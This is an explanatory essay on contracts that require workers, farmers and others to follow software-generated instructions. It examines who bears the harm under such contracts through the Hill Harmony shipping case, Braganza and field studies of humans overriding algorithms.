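# Contracts that require people to follow algorithmic instructions, and who bears the harm

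## What these contracts are and who the parties are

Some contracts oblige a person to follow instructions that a company produces with software. A van driver delivers parcels in the order a routing program computes, and a farmer under contract to a food processor sprays on the dates a crop model gives. A motorist with a tracking device in the car keeps to limits an insurer sets, and a doctor orders tests in the sequence a health insurer's system will pay for. An instruction is a *binding instruction* if the contract requires the person to follow it, makes payment depend on following it, or penalises the person for departing from it. Most of these instructions are sensible. The clause matters when someone follows an instruction and damage results, because that person had given up some of the freedom to do otherwise.

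### A van on the mudflats

An Amazon delivery driver trying to reach Foulness Island in Essex, on the east coast of England, followed a GPS route onto the Broomway, a six-mile path over tidal mud. The path is about 600 years old, and the coastguard advises people to walk it only with a guide. According to parish records, a hundred people have drowned there. The proper route onto the island passes through a barrier beside a security office. The driver got out safely and told Amazon, which arranged for a local farmer to extract the van, according to the coastguard's account in Kolirin's *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto ‘dangerous’ mudflats*. Amazon said it was investigating.

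It is unclear from that account which program drew the route or what the driver's contract required. Amazon sets policies for its "delivery service partners", the small firms that employ the drivers of many Amazon-branded vans. Bloomberg reporters saw a version of these policies, and SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Work Rules Govern Tweets, Body Odor of Contract Drivers* (2021) reports their finding that drivers must follow instructions from Amazon's delivery app. Suppose the Essex driver worked under a similar term and the route came from the app.

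Amazon would then be the *instructing party*, the company that issues the instruction through software. The driver would be an *instructed party*, and so would the delivery firm, which promises Amazon that its drivers will comply and requires them to do so. One such firm warns its drivers, on a page titled *Amazon requirements*, that the rules are "not optional or change-able by us" and that ignoring them can lead to dismissal. If a separate company had made the map or the routing program, it would be the *tool supplier*. A walker struck by the van on the path would be the injured third person, who signed no contract and has never seen the app.

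The small firm in the middle makes responsibility harder to assign. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which covers platform work, mentions the "blurred responsibilities" that subcontracting chains produce. The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) calls such a firm an "intermediary" and leaves each country to divide responsibilities between it and the platform. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes the convention as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work.

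The same cast turns up in other trades:

| Setting | Instructing party | Instructed party | A typical instruction | Who else can be hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery and ride-hailing | Platform | Driver, or the firm that employs the driver | Take this route, in this order | Other road users |
| Contract farming | Agribusiness | Farmer | Plant, spray or feed on this date | Neighbours, people who eat the product |
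| Telematics insurance (priced on recorded driving) | Insurer | Policyholder | Stay under this speed, avoid these hours | Other road users |
| Clinical care | Health payer or hospital | Clinician | Try this treatment before that one | The patient |

In any of these settings the instructing party may write its own software or buy it from a tool supplier.

### Four kinds of harm

A bad instruction can cost the instructed party money. The delivery firm in Essex might have to pay a recovery bill, lose the use of a van and leave a day's parcels undelivered, while a farmer can lose the year's crop. These are losses to the instructed party's own business. Because that party has a contract with the one giving the instructions, the argument about who bears the loss usually starts from the contract's terms.

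A contract between Amazon and a delivery firm cannot by itself take away the claim of an injured third person, such as the walker on the Broomway, who never agreed to it. It can determine which of the two companies ends up paying after the walker has gone to court.

Other instructions harm people by denying them a service. For example, a payer's rules steer a doctor away from ordering a scan, or a dispatch rule leaves an address unserved. Such denials are hard to trace, since a patient who never gets the scan may have no way of knowing whether the doctor thought it unnecessary or was following the payer's software.

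Another harm is the sanction for not complying, which falls on people who use their own judgement, even when they use it well. A driver who stops at the edge of the mud saves the van and endangers nobody, but may still finish the day with a lower score or lose the work. Sanctions can be far out of proportion to the lapse. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) reports testimony from a driver, Deion Steppes, that Amazon took him off the road over an unfinished five-minute training video and that he then went weeks without pay. The size of the sanction also affects the other harms, because the more people stand to lose by refusing, the more often they will carry out an instruction that looks wrong.

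### The legal notions

A *contract term* is a promise or stipulation that the parties have made part of their agreement, so that a court will enforce it. It need not appear in the document they signed. For example, Eidelson reports that a 2023 version of Amazon's delivery contract, which became public as evidence in a US labour-board case, binds the delivery firm to Amazon's future policies "as if they were written in their entirety in this Agreement".

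*Negligence* does not require a contract. Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts* defines it as a failure to use reasonable care that results in injury or damage. The *standard of care* is what an ordinary, prudent person would have done in similar circumstances or, for a doctor, what a competent doctor would have done. VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* lists four elements that a claimant has to show. The first two are that the defendant owed a duty of care, which is separate from any duty under a contract, and that the defendant breached it. The other two concern the harm and its cause. More than one party can be negligent over the same event. In Essex, one could ask both whether a careful driver would have turned onto the mud and whether a careful mapping company would have marked a tidal footpath as a road.

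*Vicarious liability* makes one person legally responsible for harm that another caused, usually because the first employs the second. In an example from Justia's *Vicarious Liability in Personal Injury Lawsuits*, a delivery company's employee runs a red light on a delivery, and the injured motorist can claim against both the driver and the company. The company is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well, provided that the driver was acting within the scope of the job, a condition that Open Casebook sets out. A company is usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors. But courts decide who is independent partly by asking who controls the details of the work, so a company that issues very detailed binding instructions may be helping to show that its workers are employees and that it is liable for the harm they cause.

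An *indemnity* is a promise to repay another party's losses, including damages it owes to an injured person. SupplyChainBrain reports that Amazon's delivery firms must "defend and indemnify" it in cases over their drivers' acts, including those involving death or injury. Suppose a court orders Amazon to pay an injured pedestrian $500,000. The pedestrian collects from Amazon, which then recovers the $500,000 from the delivery firm or its insurer. If the firm has little money and too little insurance, Amazon pays the rest itself.

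A *disclaimer* is a term or notice by which a party refuses to accept responsibility. There is one in the Essex story. QinetiQ, the defence company that manages Foulness for the Ministry of Defence, publishes guidance under which neither body accepts responsibility for recovering stranded vehicles. Kolirin quotes it as calling recovery "the sole responsibility of the vehicle owner". A tool supplier can write a similar disclaimer for its routes or recommendations. Whether a court will enforce it depends on the country, who relied on it, and whether property was damaged or a person was hurt.

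### What is old and what software changes

People worked under binding instructions long before software existed. Factory workers took them from foremen, franchisees followed manuals, and ships' masters still take orders from charterers. One dispute over a charterer's orders led to a ruling on a problem that closely resembles the modern one. Under a time charter, a shipowner hires out a ship and its crew for a period, and the charterer decides where it trades. The charterers of the *Hill Harmony*, on the advice of a weather-routing firm called Ocean Routes, ordered the ship to cross from Vancouver to Japan by the shorter northerly route. The master had met heavy weather on a similar voyage some months earlier and took the longer southerly route. The charterers refused to pay for the extra time and fuel.

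Arbitrators sided with the charterers, but two English courts sided with the owners. In December 2000 the House of Lords ruled for the charterers in *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*. It held that the choice of route was part of how the charterers employed the ship, so the master had to follow their orders unless he had a good safety reason not to. He had none, because 360 vessels had taken the northerly route over three months and wanting calmer water did not count as a safety reason. As in the Essex story, an adviser recommended a route, a company turned the recommendation into an order, and a person on the spot had to carry it out.

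The shipping arrangement protects the side that takes orders in two ways. Lord Hobhouse, as quoted in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001), says the master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk its owners have not agreed to bear, and in extreme situations must refuse it. The charterers also generally indemnify the owners for the consequences of complying, according to UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, a note by a shipowners' insurer. In Amazon's delivery contract, by contrast, the firm that follows the instructions indemnifies the company that gives them. The comparison is a little unfair, because shipowners generally keep the risks of navigation, and careless driving is much like bad navigation. But Bloomberg's account of the Amazon clause mentions no exception for a driver who was doing what the app required.

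Software has made instructions of this kind common. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which uses "algorithmic management" to mean software that wholly or partly automates the tasks of human managers, reports a survey of over 6,000 managers in six countries. According to an OECD brief on the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of the managers in the United States work at firms that use software to instruct workers, compared with an average of 69% in four European countries and 25% in Japan. These instructions include shift schedules and client assignments, so the figures don't show how many of the instructions are binding.

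The instructions are also more individual and far more frequent. The *Hill Harmony* dispute concerned one order for one ocean crossing. An Amazon driver gets a route made for that van on that day, and drivers told Eidelson that on some days they had an average of two minutes per stop. At that pace, drivers have little time to consider whether the next instruction makes sense. Amazon says that it sets no fixed quotas and that most routes finish early or on time.

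A foreman could not watch everyone all the time, so workers could depart from rules that looked strict on paper without being noticed. Amazon receives drivers' live locations, ranks drivers on leaderboards and marks in yellow, orange or red the places where it thinks they have lingered. A detour that no foreman would have noticed now leaves a record. The record could also help the instructed party, since a driver could use it to prove they followed the route, but the instructing party usually holds it.

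Software also lets the content of the promise change after signature. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, includes in that category agreements in which an algorithm fills a gap in the terms after the parties have signed. Contract law has long allowed gaps, as when people agree to pay the market price on some future date. Scholz thought that most gap-filling algorithms would fit existing doctrine, but warned that they may encourage gaps that are too broad. A promise to follow whatever route the app gives leaves a very broad gap, and the instructing party's own software fills it, whereas neither side controls a market price.

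People who receive an algorithmic instruction are often not told the reason for it. Amazon has its delivery firms tell drivers to "trust your delivery route" even where it "may seem circular", because the routes avoid left turns and other slow manoeuvres. This is reasonable general advice, but a driver who has learned that odd-looking routes are usually right has lost the best cue for spotting a wrong one. Amazon told Eidelson that the message was a recommendation, not a mandate, and that drivers may change the order of stops, but some drivers said their managers had told them to follow the route exactly. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who use such tools said they could not follow the software's logic, and 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision is wrong.

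Lawmakers have started to respond, mostly for platform work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring the EU directive into national law. According to the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024), the directive forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. The ILO convention would let platform workers leave a situation they reasonably believe to be an imminent and serious danger "without suffering undue consequences", a right similar to the ship's master's right of refusal. It would also entitle them to a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work, though a single bad route would probably not qualify. The convention takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so not before June 2027.

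Many of the clauses that now require people to follow software output do not mention software. The charter term that bound the master of the *Hill Harmony* referred only to orders about the ship's employment. Amazon requires the drivers it engages directly, through its Flex programme, to "follow operational procedures and safety instructions", which could equally describe a printed manual. The wording of a farmer's promise to follow the advice of the company's field staff stays the same when the staff start getting their advice from a model.

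Courts have seldom ruled on whether that makes a difference. Contracts like Amazon's send disputes to private arbitration, and other cases settle. A labour-board case over Amazon's control of one Californian firm's drivers produced thousands of pages of evidence, but in April 2026 the government agreed to a settlement that left the question of control undecided. The drivers' union has appealed. The firm owner's own lawsuit went to arbitration. So most of the law on who pays comes from disputes about human orders, and it is not always easy to apply to algorithmic instructions. The arbitrators in the *Hill Harmony* could test the master's refusal against 360 other ships on the same route, but when a program computes a route for one van on one evening, there are no other drivers to compare.

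## When an instruction is binding

BIMCO's *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006* (2006), a standard term from an international shipping association, distinguishes charterers' routing instructions from routing information. The ship must take the customary route unless the charterers instruct otherwise, but the master may deviate on reasonable grounds for thinking the route unsafe. If the charterers only pass on weather-routing information, the master need not follow it but must still comply with the weather service's reporting procedure.

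### Duty, condition and priced choice

A *duty* is a term that a party must follow or be in breach of contract. If a contract says "the driver shall follow the route", a driver who goes another way breaches it. The instructing party can then claim compensation for its loss and can sometimes end the contract.

A *condition* makes a payment or cover depend on having followed the instruction. Suppose a food processor will pay for a crop only if the farmer sprayed on the dates its model gave. A farmer who sprays later has broken no promise but cannot claim the price. Insurers often make cover depend on compliance in the same way. (Lawyers also use "condition" for a promise so important that breaking it lets the other side end the contract. The word does not have that meaning here.)

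A *priced choice* lets the person depart from the instruction, but doing so lowers their pay, raises the price they are charged or lowers their score. For example, a platform might pay $3 less for a delivery that strays from the computed route, or offer fewer jobs to drivers who often stray.

*Advice* is a recommendation that a person can ignore without losing anything under the contract. The wording of a message is a poor guide to whether it is advice. Some drivers say that Amazon's "recommendation" to trust the route reached them as an order. A better test is what the person loses by departing from the instruction when it is wrong. If they would lose a week's work, the instruction is binding even if the app calls it a suggestion. A stern instruction that they can ignore without loss is not binding in the sense used here.

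On this test, a duty can be milder than it sounds, because courts normally base damages on the loss that the breach caused. A driver who ignores a route and so avoids a flooded road has probably saved the company money and would owe it little or nothing. Under a condition or a priced choice, the money depends on whether the person complied, even if departing from the instruction did no harm, unless the contract says otherwise. The main threat behind a duty is often that the instructing party will end the contract, especially when the instructed party earns most of its income from that one company.

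### What it costs to depart

An example with invented numbers shows how a sanction changes what people do. A routing program sends a van down a track that may be flooded. If the instruction is wrong, following it will cause $50,000 of damage, and the driver will bear $2,000 of that. Taking the main road instead causes a delay that costs the platform $20, and the platform charges the driver $200 for leaving the route.

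Call the chance that the instruction is wrong *p*, the driver's part of the harm *H*, and the sanction *S*. By departing, the driver avoids an average loss of *p* × *H* and pays *S*. A driver who cares only about money therefore departs when

*p* × *H* > *S*

If *H* is $2,000 and *S* is $200, the driver obeys until *p* exceeds 10%. The $200 only moves from the driver to the platform, so it is not a cost to everyone taken together. Collectively, departing from the instruction means accepting a $20 delay to avoid a possible $50,000 of damage, which is worthwhile once *p* reaches 0.04%.

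| Whose calculation (invented numbers) | Harm avoided if the instruction is wrong | Cost of departing | Depart when *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver | $2,000 | $200 | 10% |
| A driver who would bear all the harm | $50,000 | $200 | 0.4% |
| A driver who would lose $2,500 of work | $2,000 | $2,500 | Never |
| Everyone together | $50,000 | $20 | 0.04% |

At a 1% chance of flooding, the expected damage is $500 and the detour costs $20. The driver still keeps going, because the driver's own expected loss is only $20 and the sanction for taking the detour is $200. If the sanction is bigger than the driver's share of the harm, the driver obeys even when certain that the track is under water.

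Waiving the sanction whenever the instruction turns out to have been wrong helps only a little. The driver would still pay $200 each time the track turned out to be dry, so departing from the instruction is worthwhile only when *p* × $2,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × $200, or when *p* is above about 9.1%. An exception for drivers who had *reasonable grounds* when they turned off helps much more, because it protects them even if the track was dry. The BIMCO clause has such an exception.

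The formula assumes that the driver can estimate *p*, which is often the hardest part. It also leaves out fear, loyalty and concern for other people, any of which might make someone stop at the water's edge despite the $200.

### The *Hill Harmony*

The *Hill Harmony* was a shipping case about what makes an order binding and what counts as a good reason to refuse it. The master refused the northerly, "great circle" route on two crossings from Vancouver to Japan in early 1994, according to *The Hill Harmony*, a case note in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly. The refusal was based on heavy weather the ship had met the previous October, under a different charter. Steamship Mutual reports that this weather included typhoons and badly damaged the ship. *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, an earlier note in the same journal, reports that the southerly route made the first voyage about 7.7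 days longer. The charterers claimed almost $90,000 for the extra time and fuel on the two voyages.

Clause 8 of the charter promised that the ship would make its voyages "with the utmost despatch" and that the master would follow the charterers' orders about the ship's employment. As Steamship Mutual points out, no clause required anyone to follow the weather-routing firm, Ocean Routes. Its recommendation was therefore only advice until the charterers ordered the ship to follow it. The question then was whether that order concerned *employment*, which the charterers controlled, or *navigation*, which was left to the master.

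The owners said the choice of route was a matter of navigation. They also relied on a charter rule excusing a shipowner for the master's errors in navigating the ship. Most of the arbitrators rejected this defence because the master had chosen the southerly route before sailing and had not changed course at sea.

In the High Court, Mr Justice Clarke held instead that employment covers where the ship goes, while navigation covers how it gets there, including the choice of ocean route and which side of an island to pass. UK P&I Club observes that, on this view, the master could take any route, justified or not. The Court of Appeal also found for the owners, treating the choice of route as navigation because the master had made it in good faith out of concern for the ship's safety.

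The House of Lords restored the arbitrators' award. Lord Bingham held that charterers may order a ship from A to B and, subject to safety and to the terms of the charter, "may also direct the route to be followed between the two". Lord Hobhouse tied the choice of ocean route to the ship's schedule and its "earning capacity", which is what a charterer pays for. He also gave a simpler reason, that the promise of utmost despatch already obliged the ship to take the shortest usual route, so the charterers had ordered only what the owners owed them. He therefore called the question about employment "academic", but still answered it in the charterers' favour. This makes the case somewhat weaker support for an order to take a strange or roundabout route.

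The quality of Ocean Routes' advice played little part in this reasoning. Lord Hobhouse relied on the length of the route and on the 360 ships that had used it, and did not need to ask how the firm made its forecasts. The charter made the order binding. If a court treated a delivery contract in the same way, a driver would have to follow a route even if the program behind it was mediocre, unless an exception applied.

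The master could refuse risks that the owners had not agreed to bear, but not ordinary heavy weather, because ships are built to cope with it. A master may still refuse an unsafe port or change course to avoid danger, but the owners pay if they cannot justify the decision. A New York tribunal reached a similar result in another dispute over a longer route, although UK P&I Club considers the facts of that case less favourable to the charterers.

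The timing of the reason for ignoring an instruction also matters. Lester Aldridge's *Arbitration Ruling Rejects Retrospective Weather Report in Charterparty Dispute* describes a recent London arbitration in which a master ignored the route that the charterers' weather-routing company recommended to avoid a storm. The ship instead went through the Kanmon Strait in Japan, which the owners said was safer. This route was about 320 miles longer by the charterers' account, and it delayed the ship by more than a day. Six months into the dispute, the owners obtained a supporting report from another routing agency.

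The arbitrator gave the report no weight, partly because the master could not have relied on it when choosing the route. The owners had wanted to change crew on the way, and had not mentioned safety when they asked for a different route. The weather company's own report from the time also showed that the storm would have missed the ship.

This approach suits a person who had good grounds and recorded them, but it disadvantages someone who was right on instinct. A ship's master keeps a log and can message the charterers before changing course, but a van driver with two minutes for each stop may have no practical way to record why a road looked wrong.

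### Does signing mean agreeing to every later instruction?

Companies that issue binding instructions can defend them with a simple argument:

1. A person who signs a contract agrees to its terms, read or unread.
2. One of the terms is a promise to follow instructions that the company will give later.
3. A person who promises to follow a class of instructions agrees to every instruction in that class.
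4. So the person has agreed to each later instruction, including the one that caused the damage.

Agreeing to follow an instruction does not imply that a person should bear its consequences. Under a time charter, the owners agree to follow the charterers' orders, but the indemnity generally makes the charterers bear the consequences.

Contract law largely accepts the first premise. Scholz summarises a well-known defence of it by the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who holds that people who accept a standard form need not understand it, because accepting it shows their consent "to be legally bound". Even Barnett excludes terms that "exceed some bound of reasonableness". The second premise can be checked by reading the contract, so most of the difficulty lies in the third.

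The House of Lords accepted something like the third premise in the *Hill Harmony*. The owners could not have listed their future orders when they signed the charter, but those orders still bound them. However, they knew what kind of orders to expect. Both sides understood ocean crossings, the charter limited the orders to the ship's employment, and the owners could set a rate of hire that reflected the risks. The argument gets weaker as the class of instructions gets vaguer. A driver who promises to follow delivery routes can predict most of the instructions, though perhaps not one to drive along a tidal footpath. A delivery firm that promises to obey whatever policies Amazon may write in future can predict much less.

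Consent is harder to establish if nobody could have known the instruction when the contract was signed. People who skip the small print could have read it, and Scholz accepts that it may be rational not to. With what Scholz calls a "black box" algorithm, whose logic people cannot in practice follow, there is no fixed text to read, and neither party knows what the algorithm will do.

### Scholz on enforcing contracts that algorithms fill in

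Scholz aims this objection mainly at algorithms that negotiate, meaning those that decide whether to make a contract, with whom and on what terms. A company that uses such an algorithm has shown that it wants to do business but, in Scholz's view, may not have shown an intention to accept any particular deal. Its promise may also be *illusory*, meaning that it commits the company to nothing, as in "I will do this if it suits me". Scholz therefore concludes that black-box contracts are probably unenforceable under ordinary contract doctrine.

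Binding instructions mostly belong with the gap-filling algorithms, which Scholz finds easier because the parties have at least agreed to be bound. Scholz sorts only the negotiating algorithms into black boxes and "clear boxes", whose logic people can follow, but a gap-filling algorithm can be a black box too. If a contract requires a farmer to follow whatever a model recommends, and nobody can predict or explain the recommendations, the farmer has agreed to be bound but has little idea what they will have to do.

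Scholz's remedy is to treat the algorithm as a "constructive agent" of the company that uses it. In law, an agent can commit another person to a contract. The company would answer for the algorithm's acts much as it does for a purchasing manager's, though the algorithm would not become a legal person. The company could authorise those acts in advance or ratify them, which means accepting them afterwards with knowledge of what the algorithm did. Scholz expects ratification to be more common, because companies often cannot foresee each decision well enough to authorise it.

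The company would also need to produce evidence that it meant to be bound. Scholz suggests that it could have a human approve each transaction, run a second program that reports on the algorithm in real time, or insure against the algorithm's unexpected results. Insurance seems the weakest evidence, because it shows that a company expects some bad outcomes but gives little evidence that it intended the particular contract.

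Scholz applies the theory to The DAO, an investment fund that ran on computer code. In 2016 someone exploited a weakness in the code to take about $50 million. Scholz argues that the code bound the investors, so they should not get their money back. Scholz admits this is "rather harsh" but thinks it would make people more careful about the code they put in charge.

Under this theory, a party that gives binding instructions through software could not disown them. If the app sends a driver onto the mud, the platform has sent the driver there, just as if a dispatcher had telephoned. This would help the driver in a dispute about whose decision it was. The theory does less to show that the driver agreed, because a platform can ratify only its own side of the bargain. Scholz is mainly concerned with contracts between businesses and leaves aside defences such as duress and unconscionability (gross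 unfairness), which a driver or small farmer would be most likely to need.

### Terms that one side can change

Some platforms can change the contract itself as well as issue instructions under it. *Algorithmic Management, Employment, and the Self in Gig Work* (2020) concludes that an agreement between Uber and its drivers lets Uber direct the work and settle the main terms as it goes along, using the app to adjust the bargain in its own favour. The chapter argues that this freedom fits badly with what the law expects of an enforceable contract and looks more like the open-ended authority that employers have over employees.

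Employees also consent to obey orders that nobody can list in advance, and courts enforce those contracts. But employment law generally gives them something in return, such as a minimum wage or protection from some kinds of dismissal. A platform that calls its drivers independent contractors asks them for the same obedience without taking on an employer's obligations. The chapter therefore urges courts and officials who decide drivers' status to look harder at whether their contracts are really those of independent contractors. In its view, whether software or a human manager gives the orders should make no difference.

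If a court finds that a contract gives one side too much freedom, it can read a limit into the contract instead of cancelling it. Scholz cites *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, a 1917 New York case, in discussing promises too empty to enforce, but the court enforced that contract. A fashion designer had given a businessman the exclusive right to market her name, and she argued that he had promised nothing in return. The court held that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts.

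### Limits on a company's discretion

English courts often imply limits of this kind when a contract leaves a decision to one party. For example, lenders with a power to vary interest rates cannot use it however they like (Varuhas 2017, *Judicial Review Beyond Administrative Law*). The party must usually decide honestly or in good faith, and not capriciously, perversely or arbitrarily (Foxton 2018, *Controlling contractual discretions*).

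The leading case concerns Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker that BP managed, who disappeared in the mid-North Atlantic in the early hours of 11 May 2009. BP formed the opinion that he had most probably killed himself, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment, *Braganza (Appellant) v BP Shipping Limited and another (Respondents)* (2015). That opinion cost his widow a death-in-service payment, because his contract excluded the payment if, "in the opinion of" BP or its insurers, the death resulted from his own wilful act, default or misconduct, according to UKSC Blog's *Key Supreme Court Cases of 2015*.

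The judges agreed that BP had to reach its opinion rationally, but held by three to two that it had not. A&O Shearman's *Contractual discretion* (2015) concludes that the party deciding must take the right matters into account as well as reach a reasonable outcome, and may need "sufficiently cogent" evidence. The majority suggested that an unlikely conclusion needs stronger evidence and that employment contracts may call for closer scrutiny. RPC's *Supreme Court clarifies the limits on contractual discretion* notes that the two dissenting judges disagreed on both points. If the majority's suggestion about employment holds, *Braganza* could help drivers whom the law treats as employees more than those it treats as businesses.

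*Braganza* gives people under binding instructions useful but narrow protection. A court applying it examines whether the company made its decision properly, not whether the decision was correct. St John's Chambers' *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (2018) quotes Lord Sumption's explanation in an earlier case that reasonableness is an external standard for the outcome, while rationality concerns the decision-maker's "mental processes". A court could therefore uphold an instruction to take a foolish route if the company decided on it properly.

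Companies can also argue that a power is an absolute right, which they may use for any reason, rather than a discretion. According to Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on*, courts are still unsure how to tell the two apart and have shown little enthusiasm for the decision in commercial cases. The decision might therefore do little to help a small delivery firm with a standard commercial contract.

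US law addresses similar problems through the *implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing*, which courts read into contracts in general. Courts can use it against a party that uses its discretion dishonestly or in a way that deprives the other side of what it bargained for. A driver would have a strong claim against a platform that deliberately assigned impossible routes to withhold a bonus. But courts usually will not use the covenant to contradict an express term, and its scope varies from state to state. If the contract plainly allows the platform to change routes, pay or rules at any time, the driver has a much harder case.

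The English test is awkward to apply to software because a routing program has no mental processes to examine. A court would probably have to look at the people who chose the program and the information they gave it. That could sometimes help the instructed party, because a list of the program's inputs would show whether they included tide tables, while proving that a dispatcher never thought about the tide is difficult. But a driver would first have to get the list, which the instructing party or its tool supplier usually holds. Neither *Braganza* nor the covenant gives a driver at the edge of the mud a clear right to stop. At most, they help in a later dispute about the company's decision.

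## What is lost and gained when a person may not depart from the instruction

A driver at the edge of the mud can see that the tide is in, while the routing program may have no data on tides. *Discretion* is the authority to depart from an instruction based on what one knows about the case, and each such departure is an *override*. A contract that removes discretion prevents the driver from changing the route because of the tide, but it also prevents changes made out of bad habit, impatience or a wrong guess. Economists have measured these losses and gains in tax offices, courts, warehouses and shops, and the balance varies widely.

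### Formal and usable discretion

A person has *formal discretion* if the contract allows them to depart from an instruction. The discretion is *usable* if they also have the time and information to judge the instruction and face no penalty for rejecting it. Amazon says its drivers may change the order of their stops, which is formal discretion. But a driver can make little use of it if they have two minutes for each stop, do not know why the app chose the route and have a manager who insists that they follow it.

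Even people with strong formal powers can feel pressure to comply. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. The judges were free to ignore it, yet a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would bear if a released defendant caused trouble.

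Pressure from voters can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The value of being able to override an instruction also depends on when a person gets the chance. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 customer-service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Some supervised an AI system that chatted with customers, and they could take over from it. They maintained the quality of service when they took over because the system could not solve the problem. They did worse, and made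 less effort, when the monitoring software passed them a chat after the customer had become frustrated. Workers who stepped in earlier on their own judgement limited the damage. Likewise, a driver gains little from a right to reject the route if that right starts only once the van is on the mud.

### What field studies of overrides found

Two recent experiments with Senegal's tax administration had opposite results. In the first, officials in 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Dakar used their judgement to value properties for tax. In 47 others, an algorithm computed the values from satellite images and details that officials had recorded. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared both with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. The algorithm's average error was 45% smaller than the officials'. A version that used nothing from the officials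 did better, with an error 56% smaller than theirs, because they had recorded some of the details wrongly.

In the second experiment, which Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion and were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that the inspectors were highly skilled and that the designers of the audit algorithm had no data on true evasion. The designers of the property algorithm, by contrast, had 4,916 professional valuations.

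Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried replacing managers' discretion in assigning cases to legal analysts with an algorithm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers assigned cases to some analysts, and the algorithm assigned them to the rest. Analysts in the managers' group finished about 40% of their cases by the end of the year, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower in the algorithm's group. If the algorithm made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The managers also had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have improved their choices.

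Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the gap to things managers knew that were not in the agency's records, such as who wrote well and who worked reliably under time pressure. For some cases, the agency also showed analysts a suggested completion date, which they could ignore. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly in cases that managers had assigned. Advice from the algorithm seems to have helped in this office, but letting it make the decision seems to have hurt.

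Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that most of the judges they studied would have done better to follow the algorithm. The 62 judges set bail in 37,855 cases in a large American city and overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including more than half of its recommendations to detain. To avoid mistaking leniency for lack of skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

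Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free, but the researchers could estimate it because cases were assigned to strict and lenient judges almost at random. They found that overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

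Hiring managers also made worse hires on average the more often they overruled a test of job applicants, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms as they introduced the test for low-skilled service jobs. An earlier summary of the paper covers 131 locations and reports that the test lengthened the time new workers stayed by about 15%. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not decide which managers would overrule the test. Staying in the job is also only one sign of a good hire.

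*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines workers at Alibaba's warehouses, where software specified the box for each order and the sequence for packing the items. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and packing took longer as a result. Some did so because they had better information than the algorithm and found a better solution, and others because they could not or did not want to follow the instructions exactly.

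The researchers responded by building an algorithm that predicted when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted the instruction in advance. In a randomised experiment, it reduced such switches from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages it targeted and cut their packing time by 4.5%.

### Why overrides help in some jobs and hurt in others

An override is useful when a person has relevant information that the program lacks and gives it the right weight. Weighing the information seems to be harder than having it. Bail judges who overrode the algorithm well and those who did so badly departed from it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used, but they used other information differently. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse ones gave far more weight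 to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence.

The officials in Dakar had biases too. When Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs, the officials valued the same property 31% lower if the description said the owner was retired. But they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, apparently because they made better use of local information there. The researchers conclude that a government worried about overtaxing cheap homes should let officials value the cheapest fifth and leave the rest to the algorithm.

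*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* found similarly mixed results at a car-parts retailer, where merchants who overrode the company's software reduced profits overall but did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that the software had little sales history for those products.

Tired or overloaded people may override an algorithm more often. IESE Business School describes research at the fashion retailer Zara, where most managers were more likely to reject the software's prices when they had too many to check and presumably thought least about each one. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, and those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more often.

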